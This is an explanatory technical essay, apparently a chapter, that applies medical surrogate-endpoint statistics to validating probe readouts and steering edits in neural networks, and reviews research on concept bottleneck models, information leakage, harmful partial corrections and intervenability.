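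Finally, the proportion measures how much of the edit's effect passes through the probe's readout, which may not capture the whole concept. If later layers also use information about emergencies along a direction the probe does not measure, resetting the probe's score leaves that information in place, and the calculation counts its effect as a bypass. A result of 25 percent could mean that most of the edit's effect has nothing to do with emergencies, or that the probe is incomplete.

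### Does behavior change where the readout did not?

In 2002 the statisticians Frangakis and Rubin proposed grouping patients by two potential values of their surrogate, S(0) without the treatment and S(1) with it. Patients with the same pair of values form a principal stratum. Treatment cannot change a patient's stratum, because the pair includes both possibilities. As *Hard, harder, hardest* explains, the strata are therefore like characteristics measured before the trial, such as age, and comparing treated and untreated patients within a stratum is a fair test of the treatment.

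A treatment's effect on the outcome is called dissociative among patients whose surrogate the treatment would not change, and associative among patients whose surrogate it would change. For a good surrogate, the average dissociative effect is zero, which Gilbert and Hudgens call average causal necessity. They also require sufficiency, meaning that a large enough change in the surrogate always comes with a change in the average outcome.

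A trial cannot observe the same patient's response both with and without treatment. Gilbert and Hudgens address this for HIV vaccine trials. Almost nobody on placebo develops an immune response to HIV, so S(0), the response without the vaccine, is effectively known. They estimate how the placebo patients would have responded to the vaccine from a measurement taken before the trial. This works only if that measurement predicts the response and has no further connection with infection once the response is known.

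With a model, the researcher can run each message with and without the edit and record both results. The 100 messages in the earlier example, where the edit turned on the emergency concept in the wrong cases, fall into the following groups.

| Messages | Did the concept change? | Right without the edit | Right with the edit | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minor ailments and 20 plain emergencies | Yes | 50 | 20 | −0.60 |
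| 50 understated emergencies | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dissociative effect is zero, as it should be for a good surrogate. Gilbert and Hudgens also suggest a summary score, the size of the associative effect divided by the sum of both effects' sizes, which here is 1, its maximum. But the edit made the advice worse. Only their one-sided version of sufficiency reveals the problem, because it requires outcomes to improve where the surrogate rises.

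An associative effect may not pass through the surrogate either. Taylor and colleagues describe patients in whom a drug improves both the surrogate and survival, but who would have survived on the drug even if something had blocked the change in the surrogate. Similarly, an edit might raise the emergency readout and change the advice on the same messages, but change the advice entirely through its effect on fear. To test for this, the researcher has to hold the readout fixed on those messages.

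Few messages show a readout change of exactly zero, because adding a vector usually shifts later readouts at least slightly. A researcher can choose a tolerance below which changes count as zero, or plot the change in behavior against the change in readout and check whether both approach zero together.

Random sampling of words is a further complication. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) treats a network as deterministic, meaning that the same input with the same edit always gives the same activations and output scores. A readout taken before the first word can therefore be fully observed both with and without the edit. But a language model often picks its words at random according to those scores, so its reply can differ between two identical runs.

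Suppose the right advice on a message is to seek immediate care, and the model gives it with probability 0.6 with or without the researcher's edit. If she independently samples one reply each way, the edit will appear to correct the advice 24 percent of the time and to spoil it another 24 percent of the time. Sampling 100 replies each way reduces the standard error of the difference in the rate of good advice to about 7 percentage points. Using the same random numbers for both runs also removes some noise, but once the two replies differ by one word, the later random numbers apply to different texts. The researcher can therefore estimate how an edit changes the probability of good advice on each message, but whether a particular reply would have been different without the edit depends on how she chooses to match the random draws.

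### Do edits that move the readout more also move behavior more?

Another approach drops the question of how an effect reaches the outcome and asks only whether the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome. Statisticians collect many completed trials and plot one effect against the other, with one point for each trial. For a model, each steering vector can serve as a trial. Suppose four vectors have these average effects over the same set of messages:

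| Vector | Readout shift | Behavior shift (percentage points) | Shift on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | −1.7 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2.1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5.9 |
| D | 4 | 11 | 9.7 |

The least-squares line is y = −5.5 + 3.8x, so each additional unit of readout goes with 3.8 more points of behavior. R², the share of the variation in behavior shifts that the line accounts for, is 0.84. The line crosses zero at a readout of about 1.45 (5.5/3.8). It predicts that a vector that improves the readout by less than this will worsen the behavior, as vector A did.

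The R² of 0.84 is poorly determined because it rests on only four points. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials* would class that value as "very good", but it falls to 0.60 without vector D and rises to 0.98 without vector C. R² can be similarly unstable in clinical trials. *Evaluation of Minimal Residual Disease as a Surrogate for Progression-Free Survival* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined four trials in follicular lymphoma, a blood cancer, to see whether a drug's effect on the number of patients with detectable cancer cells predicted its effect on how long patients lived without the disease getting worse. One estimate of R² was 0.24 with all four trials and 0.97 with one left out.

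Even a well-estimated R² doesn't tell a researcher what to expect from a new vector. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* describes this difficulty as a reason for the surrogate threshold effect, which Burzykowski and Buyse proposed in 2006. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which one can conclude that the treatment also affects the outcome. The usual way to find it is to draw a 95 percent prediction interval around the line and see where its lower edge rises above zero. For a new vector with readout shift x, the lower edge is

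−5.5 + 3.8x − t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(x<sub>i</sub> − x̄)²)

where n is the number of vectors, s is the typical distance of the points from the line, x̄ is the average readout shift, and t is a multiplier that grows as n shrinks.

This is stricter than asking where the line crosses zero, because it allows for both error in the line and the scatter of individual vectors around it. Here s is 2.6 points and t is 4.3. At a readout shift of 4, the line predicts a gain of 9.7 points, but the interval runs from −5.0 to 24.4. At larger shifts, the interval widens faster than the line rises, so its lower edge never reaches zero and these four vectors give no threshold. With 40 vectors scattered in the same pattern, the threshold would be about 2.5. With an unlimited number, it would still be about 2.4, because individual vectors would still fall above and below the line.

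Measurement error can also create an association where none exists. In *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, Long, Roy and colleagues (2026) simulated sets of ten trials, with 20,000 people per arm, in which screening had no effect on late-stage cancer or deaths. A standard regression still found a significant relation between the estimated effects on the two outcomes in 94 percent of the sets. By chance, the screened group in some trials had fewer late-stage cancers, and therefore fewer deaths. When screening had real effects that varied across trials but were unrelated to each other, the false-positive rate was 17 percent, and increasing the trials to 100,000 people per arm lowered it to 7 percent.

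A researcher would make this mistake if she tested each vector on its own small sample of messages and compared the results with a different, unedited sample. A sample that happened to include more heart attacks would produce both a higher emergency score and more urgent advice. Running the same messages with and without each edit removes most of the problem. Measuring the readout shift on one set of messages and the behavior shift on another removes the remaining shared error.

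Even if an intermediate measure is associated with the outcome across patients, treatment effects on the two may not be closely associated across trials. Cancer patients whose tumors shrink live longer than those whose tumors do not. But *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming) cites a review of 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumors. Across those trials, the correlation between the effects on tumor response and the effects on survival was only 0.57. Similarly, a probe that accurately predicts which messages will get urgent advice may not reliably predict which vectors will make the advice more urgent.

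### Conditions that exclude the paradox

None of these tests rules out an edit that improves the readout but harms the outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* gives conditions that rule this out when treatment, surrogate and outcome each take two values and researchers have not yet measured the outcome under the new treatment. To use them, researchers need to know how the surrogate and outcome are distributed without the treatment, how often the surrogate is good with the treatment, and the average effect γ of the surrogate on the outcome.

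In the example with 100 messages, the concept was off in every message before the edit. Turning it on in all of them would improve the advice by γ = 0.20 on average, but the edit turned it on in only half. In the worst case, all the messages that would benefit are in the half where the concept stayed off, and they could contribute up to 0.50 to γ. So the researcher can be sure that the edit helps only if γ exceeds 0.50. In this example γ was 0.20, and the edit did harm.

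The general condition, if the treatment acts only through the surrogate, is that γ must exceed the smaller of two quantities:

2P(Y = 1, S = 1 | Z = 0) + P(Y = 0, S = 0 | Z = 0)

P(S = 0 | Z = 1) + P(Y = 1, S = 1 | Z = 0)

If there may be a bypass, the requirement becomes γ<sub>1</sub> > P(Y = 1 | Z = 0) + P(S = 0 | Z = 1), where γ<sub>1</sub> is the effect of the surrogate while the treatment is in place. Both probabilities are 0.50 for the 100 messages, so γ<sub>1</sub> would have to exceed 1.00. No average effect on a yes-or-no outcome can exceed 1, so the researcher could never exclude the paradox this way.

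Knowing only that γ is positive is never enough to exclude the paradox. The paper applies the conditions to intensive blood pressure treatment in people with type 2 diabetes, with survival as the outcome. It takes γ to be 0.0135. Excluding the paradox would require a γ above 0.688, or above 0.927 if the treatment might also act in other ways. When a condition fails, some possible mechanism fits the same data and produces the paradox, but the real mechanism may be different, so the result does not show that lowering blood pressure kills people.

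For most edits to models, measuring the behavior is easier than satisfying such conditions. The conditions could matter when the behavior is too rare or too dangerous to test, but the researcher would still have to learn γ some other way.

### Different messages and repeated checks

Even a surrogate that worked in one group of patients may fail in the next. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, from November 2026, addresses this problem together with the impossibility of seeing a patient both treated and untreated. Let Δ<sub>Y</sub> be the treatment's effect on one patient's outcome and Δ<sub>S</sub> its effect on that patient's surrogate. In the simplest case, the method predicts Δ<sub>Y</sub> as βΔ<sub>S</sub> and measures how much this improves on ignoring the surrogate:

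E[Δ<sub>Y</sub>²] − E[(Δ<sub>Y</sub> − βΔ<sub>S</sub>)²]

This depends on how each patient's treated and untreated results are related, which no trial reveals. The method covers a range of possibilities consistent with the data and uses the β that performs best in the worst case. If the surrogate and the outcome might move in opposite directions, β shrinks toward zero, where the surrogate is ignored.

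A positive worst-case score shows that the two effects tend to agree within patients, but a score of zero doesn't show that the surrogate is bad. A positive score by itself also doesn't rule out the paradox in averages. Suppose an edit changes the readout by +3 and the behavior by +1 on half the messages, and changes the readout by −1 and the behavior by −2 on the other half. The two changes agree in direction on every message, but on average the readout improves by 1 and the behavior worsens by 0.5.

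A researcher can run a model with and without an edit, so she doesn't need the worst-case search, but she still has to account for changes in the population. Suppose an edit raises the share of right advice by 10 points on clear messages and lowers it by 20 on vague ones. On a test set with 80 percent clear messages, the average is a gain of 4 points. In a clinic where 80 percent of messages are vague, the average is a loss of 14 points. If the researcher knows the clinic's mix, she can reweight her results to match it. The framework relies on the same kind of reweighting, and assumes that similar patients respond alike in both populations and that every kind of patient in the new population also appears in the old one. A test set entirely in English would violate the second assumption for a clinic that also receives messages in Spanish.

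Asiaee's method, from July 2026, gives statistical guarantees for tests of edits. The researcher first declares which inputs and edits her claim covers, and chooses a score that ranges from 0 to 1. The method then bounds the average score over those inputs and edits. If the number of runs, n, is fixed in advance, a standard bound puts the estimate within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true average with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.043.

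Researchers often look at results as they arrive and stop when the numbers look good, which makes this bound invalid. Asiaee's simplest remedy spreads the permitted error over all possible stopping points, which widens the margin at 1,000 runs to 9.5 points. A second method adapts to how much the scores vary and usually gives a much narrower margin. He tested both on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using sentences where it had to name which of two people received something. Copying the activations of 13 attention heads from an intact sentence into a corrupted one restored about 97 percent of the normal behavior. To guarantee that at least 90 percent was restored, the adaptive method needed 102 runs and the simple one needed 1,875.

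The guarantee covers only the declared edits. In another experiment, Asiaee compared a digit classifier with a reduced version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test swapped some units' values for those from another image and checked whether the two versions agreed. They agreed 99 percent of the time when each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but only 69 percent when the chance was 50 percent. A researcher who tries 20 vectors and reports the best one needs a stricter error limit, such as 0.05/20 for each vector. A guarantee about an average score does not show whether the edit worked through the intended concept or how many individual replies it spoiled.

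### Where the medical analogy breaks down

A model replies in seconds, so researchers can usually measure the outcome directly and use the readout to help explain why an edit worked and predict whether it will work elsewhere. They need the readout as a substitute for the outcome only when the behavior is hard to test, for example because it would appear only in rare or dangerous situations.

Researchers often compute a steering vector from the same examples they used to train the probe, so both may pick up the same accidental pattern, such as a tendency for emergency messages to be short. Steering would then reliably raise the probe's readout while barely changing the model's representation of an emergency. Blood pressure is different because the gauge measures a physical quantity and nobody designs a drug from its readings.

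A sample also means something different when the subject is a model. A trial with 1,000 patients tests a drug in 1,000 bodies, but running 1,000 messages through one model is closer to observing one patient in 1,000 situations. It can support a conclusion about further messages to that model, but not about other models, or even about the same model after more training. Likewise, four steering vectors computed from similar examples at the same layer may share a bypass, so they provide less independent evidence than four trials of different drugs. Researchers also often write the test messages themselves, so an average over those messages partly reflects their choices, whereas patients come from a population that exists independently of the study.

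Ellenberg's warning about changing treatments applies to models. DeMets and colleagues add that evidence for a surrogate may not extend even to another drug in the same class, if that drug has its own unintended effects. A researcher who has validated a readout for one steering vector may therefore need to test it again for the next.

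## Correcting concepts in a bird classifier

In a concept bottleneck model, every prediction must pass through a short list of named concepts. This should make it the easiest kind of model to correct, because there is supposed to be no path around an edited concept, whereas an ordinary network has many. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested this on photographs of birds. Corrections worked well on some of their models but failed on the most accurate one, and later researchers have used the same photographs to argue about why.

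### Two stages, trained in three ways

The dataset, known as CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers who were not bird experts labeled attributes such as wing color and beak shape, and they could disagree about whether a belly was red or reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore gave every photograph the majority labels for its species. If more than half of the crow photographs were labeled as having black wings, every crow photograph got that label. The researchers kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species shared.

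The model's concept stage, g, is an image network that takes a photograph x and gives each attribute a score, ĉ = g(x). The species stage, f, is a single linear layer that predicts a species from those scores, ŷ = f(ĉ). To intervene, a person replaces some of the scores with correct values, and f recomputes the species.

Correcting a concept changes the model's estimate of an attribute, not the attribute itself, so the correction can help even if the attribute doesn't cause what the model predicts. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may be a sign of arthritis without causing it. Correcting a model's estimate of the swelling in a knee can still improve its estimate of the arthritis.

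They trained the two stages in three ways:

- **Independent** training fits the stages separately. The concept stage learns attributes from photographs, and the species stage learns species from the true attributes.
- **Sequential** training fits the concept stage first, then fits the species stage to the scores that the concept stage produces, including its mistakes.
- **Joint** training fits both stages at once by minimizing L<sub>species</sub> + λ Σ<sub>j</sub> L<sub>attribute j</sub>, where each L is a loss, a measure of error. When λ is small, the concept stage can adjust its scores to help the species stage, even if they then match the attributes less closely.

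| Model | Attributes wrong | Species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.4% | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 3.4% | 24.3% |
| Joint, λ = 0.01 | 3.1% | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | – | 17.5% |

An error rate of 3.4 percent across 112 attributes comes to almost four wrong attributes per photograph, so a person has something to correct.

### What the corrections did

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who always knew the right attributes. The expert answered one question at a time, in random order, and each answer set a whole group of attributes, such as all those for wing color. The expert didn't answer questions about parts of the bird that the photograph didn't show.

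The corrections greatly reduced the independent model's errors, but only after a person had made several. They helped the sequential model less and did not improve the joint model, which was the most accurate of the bottleneck models without corrections.

Part of the explanation is what each species stage was trained on. The independent model's species stage was trained on true attributes, so corrected values resembled its training inputs. In the other two models, the species stage was trained on the concept stage's scores, which are distributed differently from true values.

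Koh and colleagues also suspected that the values they used for corrections were part of the problem. In the sequential and joint models, the species stage takes raw scores that can be any number, so no particular number means "present". They set a corrected score to the 95th percentile of the attribute's training scores for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". On average, an attribute is present in about one bird in ten. If the scores separate the birds well, the 95th percentile is an ordinary score for a bird that has the attribute, but the 5th percentile is lower than about 94 percent of the scores for birds that lack it. Confirming that a wing has no red on it could therefore replace a score that was already right with an unusually low one.

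To test this, they trained a joint model whose species stage took probabilities as input. Corrections worked better on this model, but its error rate without corrections was 22.4 percent, up from 19.9 percent.

They also graded arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. Correcting two of the ten reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model trained with a small λ of 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

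Koh and colleagues point out that the bird results are optimistic because they assume an expert who never makes mistakes and species whose members all look alike. The majority labels also give each species its own profile of attributes. A simulated expert who reads answers from the correct species' profile therefore passes on information about the species that a person looking at one blurry photograph would not have.

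### How information gets past the concepts

Even in a model with no other path from photograph to species, the concept scores can carry more than the concepts. The usual way to measure this is mutual information. I(A; B) is the average amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B), where H(A) = −Σ p(a) log<sub>2</sub> p(a)

A fair coin has an uncertainty H of 1 bit. Let C<sub>i</sub> be the true value of concept i, Ĉ<sub>i</sub> the model's representation of it, and Y the correct answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes task leakage, where the representation reveals more about the answer than the true concept does, from inter-concept leakage, where it reveals more about another concept j than the true concept does:

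Task leakage: I(Ĉ<sub>i</sub>; Y) > I(C<sub>i</sub>; Y)

Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉ<sub>i</sub>; C<sub>j</sub>) > I(C<sub>i</sub>; C<sub>j</sub>)

For example, suppose two equally common species both have red wings, but one has a hooked beak and the other a straight one. The true value of "red wing" is 1 for every bird, so it carries no information about the species or the beak. Suppose the model's score for "red wing" is always 0.95 for the hooked-beaked species and 0.85 for the other. Both scores round to 1, so the concept looks perfectly accurate. But the score carries 1 bit about the species, which is task leakage, and 1 bit about the beak, which is inter-concept leakage.

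The species stage can learn to predict the hooked-beaked species whenever the red-wing score exceeds 0.9. If a person then confirms that each bird has a red wing, every score becomes 1, and the model assigns every bird to that species. Its accuracy falls from 100 to 50 percent, even though no concept was wrong before the intervention.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found strong evidence of leakage in the knee X-rays by giving models only one concept at a time. A jointly trained model made much smaller errors than a predictor that received the concept's true value. If the model's prediction of the concept carried only information about that concept, it should not have been more useful than the true value. The independent and sequential models did about as well as the predictor with the true value, which is consistent with how they were trained, since their concept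 stages were not trained to predict the arthritis grade.

Some models also have a side channel, extra numbers z that the network computes from the photograph without any concept labels. The species stage computes f(ĉ, z). Researchers add side channels because a list of concepts rarely contains everything that matters for the prediction. Koh and colleagues had already warned that such a channel prevents a clean intervention on one concept, because z may also carry information about it.

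Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, show that a model can identify a bird correctly even when it gets some of the bird's attributes wrong. In a CUB photograph of a hummingbird, they masked parts of the bird that were relevant to certain attributes. Several of those attributes' scores rose when they should have fallen, and two of the four attributes shown became wrong, but the model still named the species correctly. Leakage could explain this, but the model's many other attributes may also have been enough to identify the bird.

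### A correction that lowers accuracy

Suppose two species differ only in whether they have a red wing, and a model predicts wing color incorrectly in 100 of 1,000 photographs. Its side channel flags exactly those 100. The species stage learns to use the wing color prediction when there is no flag and to invert it when there is one.

| Photographs | Predicted wing | Flag | Species before correction | Species after correction |
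|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | Right | No | Right | Right |
| 100 | Wrong | Yes | Right | Wrong |

Correcting the wing color raises the concept's accuracy from 90 to 100 percent. But the flag stays on, so the model inverts 100 values that are now correct, and its species accuracy falls from 100 to 90 percent.

This is the surrogate paradox in the strict sense. The readout here is whether the wing color is correct. In the 900 unflagged photographs, the answer is correct when the wing color is correct and would be wrong otherwise, an effect of +1. In the 100 flagged photographs, the effect is −1. The average effect is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Multiplying this by the additional 10 percent of photographs in which the correction makes the wing color correct predicts a gain of 8 percentage points, but the actual result is a loss of 10.

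The correction does not change the side channel, so it has no harmful direct effect like that of the heart drugs. The harm comes from the covariance, because the correction changes the concept only in the photographs where the model uses it backward.

A real network is unlikely to detect its own mistakes this neatly. One that could might still leave the wing score wrong and invert it downstream, because that reduces the error on species as much as correcting the score would, and when λ is small, training penalizes the wrong score only weakly.

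### Remove the leakage, or train around it

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) aim to remove leakage. They point out that ordinary training requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. In principle, a single score could encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the training objective.

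Incentives alone don't explain the leakage. In one set of generated images, the task was to name an object's shape, and orientation was irrelevant. Yet the representation in an ordinary concept bottleneck model removed about 21 percent of the uncertainty about orientation that remained once the concepts were known.

The remedy is to penalize I(Z<sub>j</sub>; X | C<sub>j</sub>), the information that the representation of concept j carries about the input beyond the concept's true value. For a yes-or-no concept, training pulls the score toward +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and adds random noise that blurs small differences between scores. To correct the concept, a person sets its score to +3 or −3, which is close to the scores the species stage was trained on.

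A test on the CUB bird dataset used twelve groups of attributes as concepts and measured how much the representation revealed about the other fifteen. In both an ordinary bottleneck model and a network without concepts, the representation removed 3.8 percent of the uncertainty about those fifteen groups. The strongest penalty reduced this to 2.4 percent, though the estimates varied by about a percentage point between runs. It also reduced species accuracy from 77.6 to 73.5 percent. A weaker penalty kept accuracy at about 78 percent and improved the model's response to corrections, whereas the ordinary bottleneck model's errors could increase as people corrected more concepts.

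Almudévar and colleagues do not regard the lower accuracy as a loss, because the extra accuracy came from information that the concepts do not name. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that this makes the models impractical, since real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. When a list is incomplete, I(Y; X | C) > 0, which means the photograph contains information about the species beyond what the listed concepts provide.

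To show the loss in accuracy, Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 bird attributes. An independent model, which has very little leakage, classified 47.6 percent of the birds correctly. A model with a side channel of 500 numbers classified 73.3 percent correctly and predicted the 22 attributes about as accurately.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. To state them for a model with a separate side channel, let Z be the side channel and let −i mean all concepts except i:

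Sufficiency: I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localization: I(Y; Ĉ<sub>i</sub> | Z, Ĉ<sub>−i</sub>) ≈ I(Y; C<sub>i</sub> | C<sub>−i</sub>)

Sufficiency means that the side channel supplies all the information about the species that is in the photograph but not in the listed concepts. Localization means that each concept affects the answer through its own score, which a person can change, and not through the side channel.

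To encourage both, he adds a term to the training loss:

L<sub>int</sub> = E[L(y, f(c, z))]

This is the average error on species after replacing every predicted concept with its true value and leaving the side channel unchanged. Under idealized assumptions, including that corrections are already localized, minimizing this error is equivalent to maximizing sufficiency. There is no such proof for localization, but Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that minimizing the error leads to it because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the place where corrections arrive is simpler than storing another copy elsewhere.

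Some of the experiments support this. Several leaky models that had not responded to corrections on the 22-attribute task did respond once L<sub>int</sub> was added to their training. With L<sub>int</sub>, the model with 500 extra numbers shared an average of 4.31 of its five highest-weighted inputs for each species with an independent model. The average was 2.01 for the leaky model trained without L<sub>int</sub>, and 4.45 between two independent models trained from different random starting points.

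Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network to predict species with no loss for predicting concepts, but overwrote 22 of its internal units with the true attribute values during training. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the units came to reflect the attributes even when they were not overwritten. Given one photograph with an attribute and one without it, the matching unit had a higher value for the photograph with the attribute about 81 percent of the time.

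Pulling scores toward +3 and −3 and training on true concepts both expose the species stage, during training, to the values that a correction will contain. This exposure matters more to the success of a correction than total leakage does. On all 112 attributes, every leaky model that Espinosa Zarlenga tested responded to corrections even without L<sub>int</sub>, though some only slightly.

Leakage still has a drawback that none of these tests measure. If a side channel supplies much of the answer, a person who has checked all 22 attributes has checked only part of what the answer depends on. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage would explain no more of the answer, because the list of attributes is incomplete either way. That is true of what one can learn about the bird, but in a leak-free model a person can at least see and change everything the species stage uses.

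### Why benign leakage can still do harm

Espinosa Zarlenga says that benign leakage does not guarantee useful corrections, because the result also depends on what the species stage does with its inputs. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, proved that the harm has no upper limit. They define the harm from correcting a set S of concepts as

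η(S) = R<sub>S</sub> − R<sub>∅</sub>

where R<sub>S</sub> is the average loss after correcting the concepts in S and R<sub>∅</sub> is the average loss before any correction. They call it endpoint harm when S contains every listed concept, and partial harm when it contains only some.

The earlier example with the flag meets both conditions exactly if the two species are equally common and the flag is equally likely for each. Sufficiency holds because wing color determines the species, so the photograph adds no information about the species. Localization holds because, once the flag is known, the predicted wing color provides the full 1 bit about the species, as the true wing color does.

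Verghese and colleagues construct a case with an incomplete list. Let C be a listed concept and U an omitted one, each equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the correct answer be the number Y = C + bU. The model's estimate Ĉ is wrong with a small probability p. Its side channel doesn't store U directly but records whether Ĉ and U differ:

Z = Ĉ ⊕ U

Here ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The final stage estimates U as Ĉ ⊕ Z and predicts Ĉ + b(Ĉ ⊕ Z). Before any correction, this estimate of U is always right because Z was computed with the same Ĉ, so a mistake about C produces an error of only 1.

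When b = 10, C = 1 and U = 0, the right answer is 1. If the model wrongly estimates Ĉ = 0, then Z = 0 and it predicts 0, which is off by 1. If a person then corrects the concept to 1, Z is still 0, so the final stage decodes U as 1 ⊕ 0 = 1 and predicts 1 + 10 = 11, which is off by 10.

With p = 0.01, the correction raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1, even though localization holds exactly and sufficiency nearly holds. The omitted concept contains 1 bit of information about the answer, and the side channel supplies all but 0.08 bits of it once C is known. A smaller p and a larger b can bring this shortfall arbitrarily close to zero and make the harm arbitrarily large.

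The proof shows that such a code is possible, but not how often training produces one. Training on L<sub>int</sub> would penalize this code directly, because L<sub>int</sub> tests the model on the true C together with the old side channel.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

A person is unlikely to check all 112 attributes of a bird and would normally make only some of the corrections. L<sub>int</sub> tests the model only after all corrections have been made, so it doesn't measure how the model behaves when some are still missing.

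Correcting only some concepts can make a correct prediction wrong, even without a side channel or leakage, if two mistakes had been canceling out. Suppose a model predicts species A whenever its score for "long beak" minus its score for "striped wing" exceeds −0.5. For a bird of species A that has neither attribute, the model wrongly scores both as 1. The difference is 1 − 1 = 0, so it predicts the right species. Correcting only the beak score gives 0 − 1 = −1 and the wrong species. Correcting both scores gives 0 − 0 = 0 and the right species again.

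Verghese and colleagues measured such effects on CUB. They formed 80 lists of 50 attributes, chosen to range from fairly informative about the species to much less informative. For each list, they trained three models with a side channel of 32 numbers: one without special training for corrections, one with L<sub>int</sub>, and one with L<sub>int</sub> and a new monotonicity penalty. They then corrected the attributes of test photographs one at a time, in the same 512 random orders for every model.

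The penalty is meant to ensure that each further correction leaves the answer no worse. If ℓ<sub>S</sub> is the loss on one photograph after correcting the concepts in S, and i is the next concept to correct, the penalty is

L<sub>mono</sub> = E[max(0, ℓ<sub>S∪{i}</sub> − ℓ<sub>S</sub>)]

The penalty is zero if a correction lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, and otherwise equals the increase in loss. There are too many possible sets S to try them all, so each training step samples five. The sampling first picks how many concepts are already correct, from 0 to 49, so that early and late corrections are equally represented. The penalty updates the side channel and the species stage but not the concept scores, because the model could otherwise reduce the penalty by distorting its concept predictions.

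Without special training, correcting all 50 attributes raised the average loss by 0.0198. After training with L<sub>int</sub>, the same corrections lowered it by 0.0019. But 91.2 percent of the sampled correction sequences still passed through at least one state where the average loss was higher than before any correction. Adding the monotonicity penalty reduced this share to 51.4 percent. It also reduced the largest rise in average loss along a sequence from 0.0054 to 0.0004, on average. Species accuracy was about 78 percent in all three kinds of model.

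The effects are small in absolute terms. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right species. If that probability starts at 0.500, a harm of 0.0198 reduces it to 0.490, and a harm of 0.0054 reduces it to 0.497. The 91.2 percent figure counts any rise in the average loss above 0.00000001 as harm, so it measures how common harmful states are but not how serious the harm is.

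The benefit is also tiny. After a person supplies the true values of 50 attributes, the loss falls by 0.0019, which corresponds to a probability rising from 0.500 to 0.501. A species stage that ignored the concepts would show no harm in any of these tests and incur no monotonicity penalty. Low harm therefore does not show that corrections work, and researchers should also report how much corrections improve the answer.

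Corrections helped much more in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, perhaps partly because he used the majority labels for each species, so each correction also carried information about the species. Verghese and colleagues used the original labels for each photograph, which came from single crowdworkers. Some of their corrections may therefore have replaced a right prediction with a wrong label, which would cause harm even if the model worked properly.

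Across the 80 lists, corrections tended to do more harm in models trained on less informative lists. This fits the idea that with a less informative list, the species stage depends more on combinations of concept scores and side-channel values, which a correction breaks up. The study made corrections in random order, whereas a bird expert would probably start with the attributes that looked wrong or mattered most. It does not show how often corrections chosen that way would do harm.

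### Teaching an ordinary network to respond

Most networks have no bottleneck, and retraining a large one to add it can take a lot of compute. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to correct concepts in an existing network and then train the network to respond to those corrections.

They first train a probe q to predict the concepts from the activations z at one layer. When a person supplies concept values c′, the method searches for new activations z′ that minimize

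λ · L<sub>concept</sub>(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

The first term makes the probe's output match the person's correction, and the second keeps the new activations close to the old ones. The rest of the network, g, then computes its answer from z′. For a single concept and a linear probe, this method nearly matches the edit described earlier, which makes the smallest change that reaches a chosen probe score.

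They define a network's intervenability as the average amount by which these edits reduce its loss:

E[L(g(z), y) − L(g(z′), y)]

To increase it, they fine-tune the layers after the edit to give the right answer from the edited activations. The earlier layers and the probe stay fixed, so the activations before the edit do not change. The method needs concept labels only for a small validation set.

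Networks that classified animals from photographs responded to the edits even before fine-tuning, but networks that classified chest X-rays did not. The X-ray networks had to decide whether an image showed any finding, and their concepts were 13 other labels from the radiologists' reports, such as fluid in the lungs or a fracture. The edits did not help these networks, even though information about a fracture should help a model decide whether there is a finding.

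Laguna and colleagues suggest that the X-ray networks did not rely strongly on these concepts. Weak probes are another possible reason, since the probe ranked a random pair of X-rays correctly about 74 percent of the time for the average concept, compared with 99 percent for the animal photographs. But in two other experiments, the networks responded somewhat even though their probes were right only about 71 or 72 percent of the time.

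After fine-tuning, the X-ray networks improved more than concept bottleneck models did when given correct concepts. They also became slightly better at the task without any edits. Their score for ranking an X-ray with a finding above one without, measured the same way as the probe's, rose from 0.789 to 0.808, compared with 0.765 for the concept bottleneck model.

This control is enough for a doctor who wants to correct the network. The result is only weak evidence of how the original network reached its answers, because fine-tuning trained the later layers to use whatever the edit wrote into the activations. Before fine-tuning, the same edits produced the intended probe output but did not improve the diagnosis.

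## Removing gender from an occupation classifier

Concept erasure tries to delete a concept from a model's activations, rather than correct it, so that later parts of the model can't use it. Researchers have often tested erasure by having a model predict people's occupations from short biographies without using their gender. The data come from Bias in Bios, a set of almost 400,000 biographies labeled with gender and one of 28 occupations, which De-Arteaga and colleagues collected from the web and published in 2019.

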